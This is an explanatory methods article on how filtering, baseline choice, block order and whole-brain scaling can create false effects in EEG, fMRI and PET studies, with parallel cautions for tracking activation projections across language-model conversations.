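| True signal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Centred five-point average | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Signal minus centred average | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 | 1 | 6 | 1 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
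| Signal minus average of this and the four previous values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 1 | −4 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

The signal is still 0 at moment 4, but the centred average is already 3 because it includes the 5 and the 10 that come next. Subtracting it leaves −3. The same dip appears after the hump, where the average still includes the high values that came before. The peak shrinks from 10 to 6 because the average includes part of the hump, which is then subtracted as drift.

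More sophisticated filters have the same problem. *Systematic biases in early ERP and ERF components* (Acunzo, MacKenzie and van Rossum) describes high-pass filtering as forcing the average signal to zero within a time window, which gets shorter as the cut-off rises. A hump that only goes up can't average zero unless there is something negative next to it. Because its average isn't zero, such a hump also contains very slow frequencies, so no filter can remove drift at those frequencies without changing the response. *Digital filter design for electrophysiological data* (Widmann, Schröger and Maess, 2014) notes that filters in general weaken everything in the targeted band, whether signal or noise.

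The last row of the table comes from a causal filter, which uses only present and past values. It doesn't change the signal before the hump, but the dip afterwards is deeper and longer. Causal filters also tend to delay or deform a response. Most EEG software therefore uses filters that use past and future values equally, often by running a causal filter forwards and then backwards. These zero-phase filters keep peaks at the right time, but they add a false dip before the response begins.

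### False effects before real ones

Tanner, Morgan-Short and Luck (2015), in *How inappropriate high-pass filters can produce artifactual effects and incorrect conclusions*, simulated a 5-microvolt hump that started 500 milliseconds after a word and lasted 800 milliseconds, resembling the P600, a slow positive response that often follows a grammatical error. High-pass filters with cut-offs of 0.01 and 0.1 Hz barely changed the hump. At 0.3 Hz and above, it shrank and a negative dip appeared on each side. The early dip fell at about the time of the N400, the negative response to words that don't fit the meaning of a sentence. With a 1 Hz filter, the hump also seemed to start about 200 milliseconds late. Someone seeing only the filtered curve might conclude that a purely grammatical error had also disturbed the processing of meaning.

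The group also looked for the same pattern in real recordings. They had 24 English speakers read sentences one word at a time. Some sentences contained a grammatical error ("Many doctors claims") and others contained a word that made no sense (wood that "was swallowed to perfection"). The equipment applied no high-pass filter, so Tanner and colleagues could later try six cut-offs on the same trials. The table gives the average response to the faulty word minus the response to a correct one, in microvolts. It omits the results at 0.01 Hz, which were almost the same as those with no filter.

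| Cut-off | Grammar, 300–500 ms (N400 window) | Grammar, 500–800 ms (P600 window) | Meaning, 150–300 ms (before the N400) | Meaning, 300–500 ms (N400 window) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.58 | 1.87 | −0.11 | −2.33 |
| 0.1 Hz | −0.31 | 2.29 | −0.01 | −2.19 |
| 0.3 Hz | −0.80 | 1.54 | 0.30 | −1.72 |
| 0.5 Hz | −1.12 | 0.81 | 0.49 | −1.43 |
| 0.7 Hz | −1.05 | 0.46 | 0.69 | −1.08 |
| 1 Hz | −0.70 | 0.33 | 0.81 | −0.66 |

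After grammatical errors, the false N400 became statistically significant with a cut-off of 0.3 Hz. At 0.7 Hz the real P600 was no longer significant, which left only the false effect. After senseless words, a positive effect appeared before the N400. It grew as the cut-off rose and became significant at 0.7 Hz. At 1 Hz it was larger than what remained of the N400. Researchers would have taken it for a P2, an earlier response, and concluded that readers had noticed the senseless word sooner than the unfiltered data suggest.

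The unfiltered grammar data already contained a small, non-significant N400, so the filter might have uncovered a real one by removing noise. But Tanner and colleagues' simulation produced the same dip from a signal with no N400. They also repeated the analysis with the 16 participants who had responded to grammatical errors mainly with a P600. In this group, filtering at 0.5 Hz changed the difference at 300 to 500 milliseconds from significantly positive to significantly negative.

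Mild filtering can still help. Tanner and colleagues simulated smaller experiments by drawing participants at random from their data, 10,000 times for each sample size. These simulated experiments detected the P600 most often with a 0.1 Hz filter, and less often with no filter. For the N400 after senseless words, no filter or a 0.01 Hz filter worked best. Tanner and colleagues suggest that subtracting a baseline from just before the word already removes most of the drift near the word, so a filter helps mainly with later responses.

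Acunzo and colleagues found an even earlier false effect. They studied the C1, a response of the visual cortex that peaks within 100 milliseconds of a picture appearing. Researchers used to think that only the physical properties of the picture affected the C1, so reports that emotion changes it imply that the brain evaluates a face within that time. They showed neutral, fearful and happy faces to 24 people, who pressed a button when a happy face appeared in the place they were attending to. Without a high-pass filter, or with cut-offs up to 0.1 Hz, the expression had no significant effect on the C1. With cut-offs of 0.5 and 1 Hz, the effect was significant (p < 0.001).

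The source was a slow positive response around 400 to 500 milliseconds, which was largest for happy faces. Participants with a bigger late difference between happy and neutral faces also had a bigger filter-induced change in the C1 (correlation 0.95). The late responses to fearful and neutral faces did not differ significantly on average, but the differences in individual participants still distorted the C1 (correlation 0.71). With a causal 1 Hz filter, which can't carry anything backwards in time, the effect on the C1 disappeared.

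### Filter, baseline correction or both

The findings on language led to an exchange in the *Journal of Neuroscience Methods*. Maess, Schröger and Widmann responded to the 2015 paper in *High-pass filters and baseline correction in M/EEG analysis*. Tanner, Norton and colleagues summarised the two main objections in that response in *On high-pass filter artifacts (they’re real) and baseline correction*. The first was that the language recordings contained too little slow noise to show the benefits of a high-pass filter. The second was that filtering should replace baseline correction, which subtracts the average voltage in a period before the stimulus.

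The argument for replacing baseline correction is that a baseline period can be hard to choose. Widmann and colleagues pointed out that a high-pass filter brings the signal back to zero by itself, so researchers don't have to choose one. In many experiments, people are already preparing a response or listening to speech before the stimulus arrives, so there is no quiet period to use. *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Generated Action Sequences* skipped baseline correction and used a 0.05 Hz filter because brain activity builds up before a voluntary key press with no clear starting point.

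One argument for baseline correction in the 2016 answer was that it can repair some of the damage from filtering. In the hump example above, the value just before the hump is −3 after the centred filter. Subtracting that baseline adds 3 everywhere, which brings the peak back from 6 to 9 but also lifts the flat stretches at both ends from 0 to 3. The documentation of MNE-Python, a software package for analysing brain recordings, includes code that recreates the dispute. It also describes a further reply, in which Maess and colleagues objected that the simulations contained no activity before the stimulus. Baseline correction carries any such activity into the rest of the trial. When the developers added such activity to the simulated signal, the results looked bad both with and without baseline correction.

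Tanner and colleagues accepted in 2015 that baseline correction creates false effects if the conditions already differ before the stimulus, but they argued that a high-pass filter doesn't fix this and spreads an inverted copy of the difference into the later signal. They also accepted that some slow potentials are brain activity that a filter would wrongly remove. On the other side of the debate, Widmann (2015), in the mailing-list message *Too much drift with just 0.1hz high-pass filtering?*, agreed that high-pass filters necessarily smear slow responses and bias whatever comes before and after them, though he wrote that the bias might be negligible at 0.1 Hz. MNE-Python's developers conclude that both groups seem to base the choice on the frequencies in the response and on whether the baseline period is quiet.

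So a weak filter plus baseline correction is a reasonable default when little happens before the stimulus, but a poor one when people are already preparing to act. Deciding whether a slow change is drift is harder. In *A Reproducible MEG/EEG Group Study With the MNE Software*, signals from different sensors were still well away from zero one second after a picture of a famous face, which could easily pass for drift. Over 2.9 seconds, most of them came back toward zero, as a slow response would. A high-pass filter reduced this late activity.

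Researchers still use widely different filter settings. Zhang, Garrett and Luck (2024), in *Optimal filters for ERP research I*, found no clear and complete answer in the literature on which settings to use. Their companion paper, *Optimal filters for ERP research II*, cites a review of emotional-face studies in which cut-offs ranged from 0.01 to 1 Hz.

### False decoding, and fitting the drift around the event

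Many EEG studies now train a classifier to tell from the voltages across the scalp which of two things a person saw or is remembering. They do this separately for each moment. If the classifier is right more often than chance, the recording contains that information at that moment.

A false dip can mislead such a classifier because an upside-down response distinguishes the categories as well as the original does. Suppose faces produce the hump in the table and houses produce the same hump pointing downwards. After the centred filter, the value at moment 4 is −3 for faces and +3 for houses. A classifier trained on moment 4 learns to label negative values as faces, and without noise it gets every trial right, although the true signals at that moment are identical.

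Van Driel and colleagues found this kind of false above-chance decoding even with a cut-off of 0.1 Hz, which Tanner and colleagues recommend for slow responses. A classifier combines data from many electrodes, so it can probably pick up distortions too small to notice in an average curve.

Decoding accuracy is therefore a bad guide to choosing a filter. *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance* varied many processing steps and found that higher cut-offs improved decoding, but it warns that cut-offs above roughly 0.3 Hz make the timing of decoding hard to interpret. It adds that non-causal filters let the signal leak into earlier moments, including the baseline period. A simple check is to repeat the analysis with a much weaker filter. *A Hierarchy of Functional States in Working Memory* first used a 0.1 Hz cut-off, then repeated the analysis at 0.01 Hz, and the results hardly changed.

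Van Driel and colleagues propose to fit the slow trend while masking the events of interest:

1. Mark every stretch of the recording in which a response could occur.
2. Fit a smooth curve, such as a straight line, to the unmarked data only.
3. Continue the curve through the marked stretches.
4. Subtract it from the whole recording.

Adding a drift that rises by 1 at each moment to the hump shows why the mask matters. A straight line fitted to all eleven values has the right slope but lies about 1.8 too high, because the hump pulls it up. Subtracting it leaves the quiet moments at −1.8 and the peak at 8.2. A line fitted to only the eight quiet moments matches the drift exactly, and subtracting it leaves the quiet moments at 0 and the peak at 10. This works only if the mask covers the entire response and the drift continues smoothly underneath it. An experiment in which one response runs into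 the next may have no quiet moments to fit a line to.

### A moving average along a conversation

A researcher tracking a projection through a conversation might also subtract a moving average or a fitted trend to remove slow changes that occur as the conversation gets longer. Suppose the projection stays at 10 for six turns. In turn 7 the user writes something upsetting, and the projection jumps to 20 and stays there.

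| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Minus centred five-turn average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minus average of this and up to four previous turns | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Minus fitted straight line | 1.9 | 0.7 | −0.6 | −1.9 | −3.1 | −4.4 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.6 | −0.7 | −1.9 |

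At the two ends of the conversation, the centred average uses whatever turns exist. This correction makes the projection seem to fall in turns 5 and 6, as if the model were responding to the upsetting message before it arrived, and makes the lasting rise look brief. Averaging over past turns avoids the false early change, but the effect still seems to wear off by turn 11. The straight line distorts the turns before the event more than the other corrections do, producing a steady decline over six turns in which the projection did not change.

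If the signal comes from a chatbot's activations, such an early change must be false, because nothing in turn 7 can affect turn 5. Researchers can test for this exactly by replaying a saved transcript with and without the upsetting message and applying the same correction to both traces. Any difference between the corrected traces before turn 7 comes from the correction.

Researchers can also add a step of known size to a real trace and measure its size after correction. Widmann gives similar advice for EEG, and LibreTexts' *Key Takeaways and References* also recommends trying any heavier filter on artificial waveforms first.

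Conversations are also short, which makes them harder to filter. Tanner and colleagues applied the same 0.1 Hz filter to their continuous recordings and, separately, to short averaged responses. The P600 was smaller and the false N400 larger in the short responses, because a filter needs plenty of data on both sides of an event. A 20-turn conversation has little extra data around each event.

Masking works for a temporary disturbance, such as one odd question in an otherwise uniform conversation. No undisturbed turns follow a lasting change, so the researcher has to fit the trend to the early turns and extend it forwards. In the example, this gives the correct rise of 10. In a real conversation, six turns may be too few to estimate where the projection would have been at turn 40, and a control conversation of the same length is a better guide.

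### How often real data resemble the simulations

Simulations can show that a correction can create an effect, but not how many published effects arose that way. To find out how many studies were at risk, Acunzo and colleagues reviewed papers that five neuroscience journals published or accepted between January 2011 and March 2012. Of the 185 relevant papers, 80 had used a filter cut-off above 0.1 Hz, and half of those had used 1 Hz or more. Among ten studies of early responses to facial expressions, six had used a cut-off above 0.5 Hz. Acunzo and colleagues don't claim that all the studies were wrong, since the bias depends on the filter, the shape of the whole response and the part of it under study.

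Research on low-pass filters, which remove fast changes, shows the risk of reading too much into a simulation. According to MNE-Python's documentation, VanRullen showed in 2011 that common low-pass filters could distort simulated data. In 2012, Rousselet found that the harm was minimal in many real recordings, and Widmann and Schröger attributed the problem partly to badly designed filters.

The invented conversation has the same limitation, because an abrupt, permanent jump in a flat line is close to a worst case for a moving average. If the projection rose by the same amount every turn, the centred average would equal the signal everywhere except near the ends. Subtracting it would create no false dip, but it would erase the rise. Acunzo and colleagues advise EEG researchers to compare the average response with and without the filter, and plotting the uncorrected projection beside the corrected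 one allows the same comparison for a conversation.

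## Experiments that change the comparison condition

Researchers decide what participants will do in the comparison condition before they record or filter any signal. Some fMRI studies have tested the effect of this choice by keeping the task the same and changing only the comparison condition.

### Rest as a baseline for memory

The simplest comparison condition is to ask people to lie still and do nothing. In *When Zero Is Not Zero*, Stark and Squire (2001) studied this condition in the medial temporal lobe, a brain region that includes the hippocampus and is needed to form new memories. They found that the region was more active during rest than during several other baseline conditions. As a result, memory tasks appeared to produce less activity when measured against rest, and in some comparisons they appeared to produce no activity or a decrease.

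One response can produce all three outcomes. As a made-up example, suppose the region's signal is 103 while people memorise pictures and 100 while they judge whether digits are odd or even.

| Signal during rest | Memory task minus digit task | Memory task minus rest |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 3 | 2 |
| 103 | 3 | 0 |
| 105 | 3 | −2 |

With $T$ for the signal in the memory task, $R$ for rest and $C$ for the digit task,

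$$T-R=(T-C)-(R-C).$$

Using rest as the baseline subtracts from the memory effect any activity the region shows at rest beyond what it shows during the digit task. Alday's late ERP effect came from a similar subtraction, but the baseline difference there was probably a chance fluctuation, which would shrink with more data. Activity at rest is systematic, so scanning more people makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

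Keeping the rest periods short might help, because people would have less time to start daydreaming. Many fMRI experiments do this by mixing brief "null trials", in which nothing happens, with the real ones. Stark and Squire used long blocks of rest in their first experiment and short null trials in their second, and found the same problem in both. They concluded that people do a significant amount of thinking during rest.

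Rest is less of a problem as a baseline when a researcher compares two tasks, A and B, because the rest level R cancels: $(A-R)-(B-R)=A-B$. A study that uses rest as its baseline can still show that new pictures produce more activity than familiar ones, but it can't show whether either kind of picture activates the region. The rest level also cancels only if it is the same for both measurements. If patients' minds wander less than those of healthy volunteers, the two groups could differ in "task minus rest" even though they respond identically to the task.

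The choice of baseline matters before brain surgery, when doctors use fMRI to locate a patient's language or memory areas. *A New Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Localizer for Preoperative Language Mapping* (2022) objects to passive baselines because they leave activity from seeing, hearing and general alertness in the result, and because nobody can control or monitor what the patient is thinking about. But an active baseline can subtract some of the activity doctors want to measure. *A Guide to Designing a Memory fMRI Paradigm for Pre-surgical Evaluation* (2020) recommends a baseline task that uses attention, language and movement but doesn't activate the hippocampus, since hippocampal activity in the baseline makes the memory response harder to detect.

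### One phoneme task, three baselines

Researchers face the same choice in language experiments. Suppose participants do a task with phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish one word from another. The brain regions that appear active may depend on whether the researcher compares the task with rest, monitoring tones or passive listening.

Each of these subtractions isolates something different. Compared with rest, the phoneme task adds hearing, attention and decision-making, so any of these could explain the result. Monitoring tones also takes attention and decisions, so subtracting it leaves mainly what is specific to speech. Subtracting passive listening removes hearing. If the passive task uses speech, the subtraction may also remove some of the phoneme processing, because listeners can't easily avoid recognising words.

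All three subtractions assume that adding a mental process to a task leaves the other processes unchanged. If people listen harder when they have to make a decision, then "task minus passive listening" includes the extra listening as well as the decision. Differences between the resulting brain maps can also be misleading, especially in a small study, because a region can narrowly pass a significance threshold against one baseline and narrowly miss it against another when the two results are almost the same. Comparing the two baselines directly avoids this problem.

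### Whether rest is a true zero

Some researchers have nevertheless argued that rest is special. In 1997, Shulman and colleagues pooled nine PET studies and found a set of regions that were less active during a wide range of tasks than in the passive comparison conditions. Researchers now call these regions the default mode network. Tasks might push their activity below its normal level, or rest might raise it above that level. Comparing rest with another task can't show which is true, because activity during that task may not be at the normal level either.

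Raichle and colleagues, in *A default mode of brain function* (2001), looked for a zero that doesn't depend on any second task. They used PET to measure the oxygen extraction fraction:

$$\text{oxygen extraction fraction}=\frac{\text{oxygen that the tissue uses}}{\text{oxygen that the blood delivers}}.$$

The fraction falls when a region becomes more active, for the same reason that the BOLD signal rises. If a region uses 40 of every 100 units of oxygen delivered, its fraction is 0.40. If delivery then rises to 130 and use to only 42, the fraction falls to 0.32. In people lying quietly awake, the fraction is roughly uniform across the brain. Supporters of a physiological baseline therefore define the baseline as the state in which no region shows this mismatch. By that definition, the default mode network is not "activated" at rest, and its lower activity during tasks is a real decrease.

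Morcom and Fletcher (2007), in *Does the brain have a baseline?*, reject the argument that the brain's physiology makes rest a general baseline. They describe that argument as relying on three points: the brain uses a lot of energy at rest, its blood supply closely matches its needs, and the default network is more active at rest than during many tasks. They question whether studies of rest can be interpreted at all, and argue that observations at rest have "no privileged status" as a measure of how the brain works.

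Part of the disagreement is about what zero means. The oxygen extraction fraction can show whether a region's blood supply matches its oxygen use, but a region could be in balance while supporting a steady stream of memories. Supporters of the physiological baseline also accept that the brain is busy at rest, and they look for clues to what it is doing in the regions that become less active during tasks. Stark and Squire's findings therefore make rest a bad baseline for memory experiments, where zero has to mean that little remembering is going on, but they don't refute the physiological definition. An fMRI researcher also can't check the balance from an ordinary scan, because the BOLD signal shows only changes in blood oxygen.

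### When the order of blocks gives away the answer

When conditions are recorded at different times, an effect of time can be mistaken for an effect of condition. In 2017, Spampinato and colleagues reported that a classifier could tell from EEG which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Six people each saw 2,000 photographs, 50 of each kind, for half a second per photograph. All 50 photographs of one kind appeared in a single block, followed by ten seconds of blank screen. The researchers divided the trials from each block between the training and test data.

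Suppose the voltage at one electrode drifts up by 1 microvolt per block, and the first three blocks show dogs, pianos and mushrooms. The voltage is then around 0 microvolts for dogs, 1 for pianos and 2 for mushrooms. A classifier could sort the test trials perfectly from this drift, even if the person had closed their eyes.

Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, repeated the experiment with one person. They showed the pictures once in blocks of a single kind of picture and once in mixed order. For the mixed recording, they also trained classifiers on deliberately meaningless labels, giving every trial in a block the same label although the block contained many kinds of picture. The table shows accuracy in percent for three types of classifier. The support vector machine is the simplest, and the LSTM (a neural network that processes a signal step by step) is the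 type that Spampinato and colleagues used. The convolutional network detects short patterns in the signal. The band-pass filter keeps only frequencies from 14 to 71 Hz, so it removes slow drift.

| Order of pictures | Label | Band-pass filter | Support vector machine | LSTM | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind per block | Kind of object | No | 100.0 | 63.1 | 85.9 |
| Mixed | Kind of object | No | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
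| Mixed | Block | No | 100.0 | 76.7 | 95.4 |
| One kind per block | Kind of object | Yes | 4.5 | 22.4 | 60.5 |
| Mixed | Kind of object | Yes | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Mixed | Block | Yes | 2.7 | 9.2 | 47.7 |

Once the pictures were in mixed order, no classifier could identify the kind of object. All three could still identify the block, about as well as they had appeared to identify objects in the first recording. After high-pass filtering, the support vector machine failed, but the convolutional network still recognised 47.7% of the meaningless labels. A high-pass filter removes slow changes in voltage, but not slow changes in the strength of fast rhythms, which could happen as a person gets tired or tenses a muscle.

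Li and colleagues also reanalysed the original recordings. The LSTM reached 93.7% on the unfiltered data, and 92.9% when given a single millisecond from a random point in each trial. The brain's response to a picture unfolds over hundreds of milliseconds, so the classifier evidently didn't need to follow that response. Filtering out everything below 5 Hz reduced the accuracy from about 93% to 29.7%. The original paper had described a band-pass filter, but its authors told Li and colleagues this was a misprint.

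In another test, Li and colleagues trained classifiers on data from five of the original six participants and tested them on the sixth, and accuracy fell to roughly chance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a classifier that had learned real responses to objects might also fail on a new person, whose brain and electrode positions would be different.

The group's later journal article, *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, avoids this difficulty by training and testing on separate recordings of the same person. The broad pattern from the first participant held in all six. When a person saw the blocks twice in the same order, unfiltered accuracy across the two recordings dropped sharply but stayed above chance. When the order changed, accuracy fell to chance, though only one of the six participants saw the blocks in a second order. This suggests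 that some of the drift repeats from one session to the next, so a second session doesn't help if it uses the same order.

From these results Li and colleagues derive a rule. A block experiment is contaminated if either of the following is true:

- The test data include trials from the same block as training trials of the same class, or from close to them in time.
- The training and test data come from sessions that showed the classes in the same order.

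### The original group's reply

Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020) agreed in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* that slow activity had inflated the original result, but rejected the claim that drift explained all of it. After filtering, their accuracy was about 50%, still 20 times the chance level. They also offered two new tests.

The first test used the ten seconds of blank screen between blocks. If classifiers identify blocks by drift, the drift should continue through the blank period, and a classifier should assign that period to the block just before or after it. Classifiers did this only slightly more often than chance. The second test repeated the mixed-order experiment with six people. Classifiers trained on meaningless block labels again did only slightly better than chance, whereas Li and colleagues had found a large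 effect.

Palazzo and colleagues blame the difference on how Li and colleagues ran and analysed their experiment:

- The recordings lasted more than 23 minutes, with no reported breaks, compared with sessions of about four minutes in the original study. Tired people respond less to pictures, which leaves mostly drift in the signal.
- Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each person. Palazzo and colleagues pooled all six people, whose drifts may differ, which makes drift harder to use.

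They could reproduce the large effect only by adding an artificial drift to their own data and analysing each person separately. They didn't have Li and colleagues' code, so they worked with their own version of the model. They acknowledged that both groups' experiments were small and that the question needed more study.

Both groups therefore accept that drift inflated the 83%, but they disagree about the remaining 50%. The results with meaningless labels show that drift alone can produce high accuracy in some recordings, but not that a classifier relies only on drift when real responses are available. The blank-screen test is evidence against a simple drift in voltage. It is less informative about other slow changes, because a classifier trained to recognise blocks while people were looking at pictures may not recognise them when the screen is blank.

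In the reply, Palazzo and colleagues' classifiers also performed at chance when objects appeared in mixed order with the correct labels. They argue that rapid switching between kinds of object weakens the brain's responses, so this failure doesn't prove that the block result is false. But neither group could identify objects once the order of trials no longer revealed the answer. The 50% also comes from the original division of trials, in which training and test data share blocks. A fairer test would show each kind of object in several blocks, change the order between sessions, and evaluate the classifier only on blocks left out of training. Until someone does that with more people, the 50% isn't good evidence that the classifier recognises objects.

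Li and colleagues found similar flaws in a significant fraction of the 122 recent EEG classification papers they examined. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern about systems that use EEG to identify which sound a listener is attending to, in *Overestimated performance of auditory attention decoding caused by experimental design*. They recorded a new dataset without blocks to find out how much of the reported accuracy depends on the design.

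### The empty prompt as a condition

Some language-model studies use an empty prompt as a zero baseline, or "turn 0", for a conversation. Like rest, an empty prompt still produces activity. The model usually receives the markers that separate turns, and sometimes a default system prompt. Its attention weights still sum to one, and its activations may already reflect preparation for a greeting.

Suppose a projection meant to track formality is 6 for a legal question, 7 for an empty prompt and 3 for a question about a cake recipe. The legal question lowers formality by 1 relative to the empty prompt but raises it by 3 relative to the recipe question. The decrease may only mean that the model starts out formal when it has nothing to respond to.

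An empty prompt is a more repeatable baseline than a person at rest, because it gives the same activations every time if the precautions for exact replay are followed. That doesn't make it neutral. People at rest think about different things, so some of their differences average out over a group. A single empty prompt has no such variation, so when its activations are subtracted, anything unusual about them enters every result with its sign reversed.

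The difference in length is also a problem. If the markers take up 10 tokens, the uniform share is 0.1, compared with 0.001 in a conversation of 1,000 tokens. Subtracting the attention shares for the empty prompt would mix the effect of the conversation with the effect of its length. A better control is a text of the same length and format that lacks only the feature under study. No single text can be neutral in every respect, so a researcher should use several and report how much the result varies between them. To compare two prompts, the simplest solution is to subtract one prompt's shares from the other's and leave out the empty prompt.

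### Keeping topic separate from turn number

Turn number can predict the topic of a conversation, just as block order predicted the kind of object. Suppose a projection rises by 1 every turn regardless of topic, and every test conversation covers cooking first and then law.

| Order of topics | Average for cooking | Average for law | Law minus cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking in turns 1–3, law in turns 4–6 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
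| Law in turns 1–3, cooking in turns 4–6 | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| Average of both orders | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

If the researcher used only the first order, they would conclude that legal questions raise the projection. Using both orders equally often removes this error. The same problem can affect a classifier that tries to recognise the topic from activations. If the researcher trains it on some turns of a conversation and tests it on others, it could score well by telling early turns from late ones. The researcher should therefore test it on new conversations in which the topics come in a different order.

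The researcher can also use meaningless labels here by mixing the topics at random, labeling turns 1 to 3 "cooking" and turns 4 to 6 "law" regardless of content, and training a new classifier. If it predicts these labels better than chance in new conversations, the activations contain enough information about position to mimic a topic effect. As in the EEG dispute, this would not prove that the original classifier relied on position.

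Swapping the order of two topics cancels the effect of position exactly only if the first topic doesn't affect the second, or if the effect is equal in both orders. A model can attend to everything earlier in its context, so a legal question may change later answers about cooking more than a cooking question changes later answers about law. Researchers can avoid this by starting a new conversation for each topic. To study a late turn, they can replay the same saved opening several times and change only the final message. If the alternative messages are equally long, their position is also the same in every version. The result holds for that opening, and researchers need to test other openings to find out whether it holds more generally.

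## Re-analyses of recordings in which the reference itself moved

A carefully chosen comparison can still mislead if the reference changes along with the signal. Brain researchers have argued for years over two such cases, one about Parkinson's disease and one about a brain rhythm called theta.

### Dividing a scan by its own average

PET scans with a radioactive form of glucose can show how much glucose each part of the brain uses. The absolute amounts typically vary by 10 to 20% among healthy people, so a study might need 50 to 200 people per group to detect a difference of 10%. Few studies have that many, so most divide each scan by its own whole-brain mean, which removes anything that raises or lowers the values across the entire brain by the same factor.

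This works only if the disease leaves the mean unchanged. Suppose a disease lowers glucose use by 10% in the cortex, which we take to be 80% of the brain, and doesn't affect the deep regions, which make up the other 20%. The mean falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92. Dividing by this mean gives the deep regions a value of 1/0.92 = 1.087, so they appear 8.7% more active although their glucose use hasn't changed. The second row of the table shows a different disease, which makes the deep regions overactive and doesn't affect the cortex.

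| What really happened | Cortex | Deep regions | Whole-brain mean | Cortex divided by mean | Deep regions divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex fell by 10% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.978 | 1.087 |
| Deep regions rose by 11.1% | 1.00 | 1.111 | 1.022 | 0.978 | 1.087 |

After scaling, the two diseases look identical, so the scaled values can't show which one a patient has. Scaled values must average one, just as attention shares must sum to one, so a fall in one place forces a rise in another. The change is also larger in the smaller part of the brain. The false rise of 8.7% in the deep regions is four times the apparent fall of 2.2% in the cortex, because the cortex is four times as large.

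### Whether Parkinson's disease makes deep brain regions overactive

*Abnormal pattern of brain glucose metabolism in Parkinson's disease* describes a typical pattern in scaled scans of people with the disease. Glucose use is relatively high in several deep regions, the brainstem, the cerebellum and the motor cortex, and relatively low in much of the remaining cortex. The high values fit a common theory that a lack of dopamine makes the subthalamic nucleus, a small deep structure, and the regions it drives overactive.

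Borghammer and colleagues suspected that the high values came from the scaling. They took blood-flow scans of healthy adults, divided them into two matched groups, and artificially lowered blood flow in parts of the cortex in one group. After whole-brain scaling, deep regions that they had not altered appeared significantly more active. Scaling also hid most of the reduction they had introduced. In one simulation, the analysis detected only 6% of the small volumes in which they had lowered blood flow by 11%. It detected 33% when they instead divided by the central white matter, which they had not altered.

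Testing whether the whole-brain mean differs between the groups is an unreliable safeguard. With 12 people per group, even a 20% drop across nearly half of the cortex produced no significant difference in the mean, so a researcher who ran this test would have wrongly concluded that scaling was safe.

The simulations show that a decline in the cortex would create the pattern, but not that this is what happens in patients. Ma, Tang and colleagues (2009), in *Abnormal regional brain function in Parkinson's disease*, replied that the pattern is real, with three main arguments:

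- Patients at an early stage had almost the same whole-brain values as healthy people of their age.
- In patients scanned repeatedly, the deep increases appeared earlier and grew faster than the decreases in the cortex or the whole brain.
- The deep increases correlated with clinical measures of the disease's progress, while the whole-brain changes did not.

The simulations weaken the first argument, because a small study can easily miss a difference in the mean that is large enough to bias the results. Scaling alone could explain the second, at least if the cortical values were scaled too, because it enlarges the change in the smaller part of the brain and shrinks it in the larger one. The third doesn't rule out a false increase, which would also track the disease because it would grow as the cortex declined. Ma and colleagues acknowledged that the absolute values in the deep regions did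 not differ between patients and healthy people. They attributed this to the greater variability of absolute measurements, which is reasonable but leaves the increase unconfirmed.

Borghammer and colleagues answered in *Subcortical elevation of metabolism in Parkinson's disease* (2009) with new analyses of other groups. After whole-brain scaling, very similar increases appeared in people with Alzheimer's disease, in people whose liver disease had affected the brain, in healthy older people and in simulated data. It is unlikely that all these conditions make the same deep regions overactive. Animals with an artificially induced form of Parkinson's disease also lacked the widespread pattern. Some structures did become more active in those animals, but they are too small for most PET scanners. When the group added a 50% increase in one such structure and 25% increases in others to their simulated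 scans, the analysis detected an increase in only one of four attempts, and only on one side of the brain.

### What absolute measurements and other reference regions found

Absolute measurements can distinguish between the two rows of the table. Borghammer and colleagues collected 21 comparisons of whole-brain values in patients and healthy people. Seven showed a significant decrease in patients, eleven a nonsignificant decrease, and three a small, nonsignificant increase. Since the average group had only 14 people, a typical study had about a one in three chance of detecting a 10% difference. When Borghammer and colleagues pooled the results, blood flow, glucose use and oxygen use were all significantly lower in patients.

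Matthews, Lerman and colleagues (2018), in *FDG PET Parkinson’s disease-related pattern as a biomarker for clinical trials*, summarise absolute measurements of glucose use in particular regions. In one study, glucose use fell most in the thalamus and parts of the cortex, and was preserved in the striatum, another deep structure. A second study found lower glucose use in the thalamus and cerebellum, but the reduction was greater towards the back of the cortex. Scaled scans show the thalamus and cerebellum as overactive, so changing the baseline reverses the sign for these two regions.

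Studies that divided by a particular region agree with the absolute measurements, but they are weaker evidence and could not have settled the dispute on their own. None of 16 blood-flow studies that divided by the cerebellum or the pons, part of the brainstem, reported increases in deep regions. But both reference regions belong to the disputed pattern, so if they really became more active together with the deep regions, dividing by them would cancel the increase. White matter has the same drawback, because it also appears raised after whole-brain scaling.

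The evidence therefore favours a widespread decline in the cortex, with most deep regions declining less or not at all. A true increase in a few tiny structures remains possible.

The pattern itself is well established. Matthews and colleagues, whose study was funded by the drug company Biogen, found it in 23 patients with mostly mild disease using two methods. In groups matched for age and sex, people who showed it more strongly also had worse movement symptoms. *Abnormal pattern of brain glucose metabolism in Parkinson's disease* reports similar patterns in Dutch, Italian and Spanish patients, and no significant sign of them in a related disorder, multiple system atrophy. These results can't show which regions changed, because both of Matthews and colleagues' methods centre each scan on its own average.

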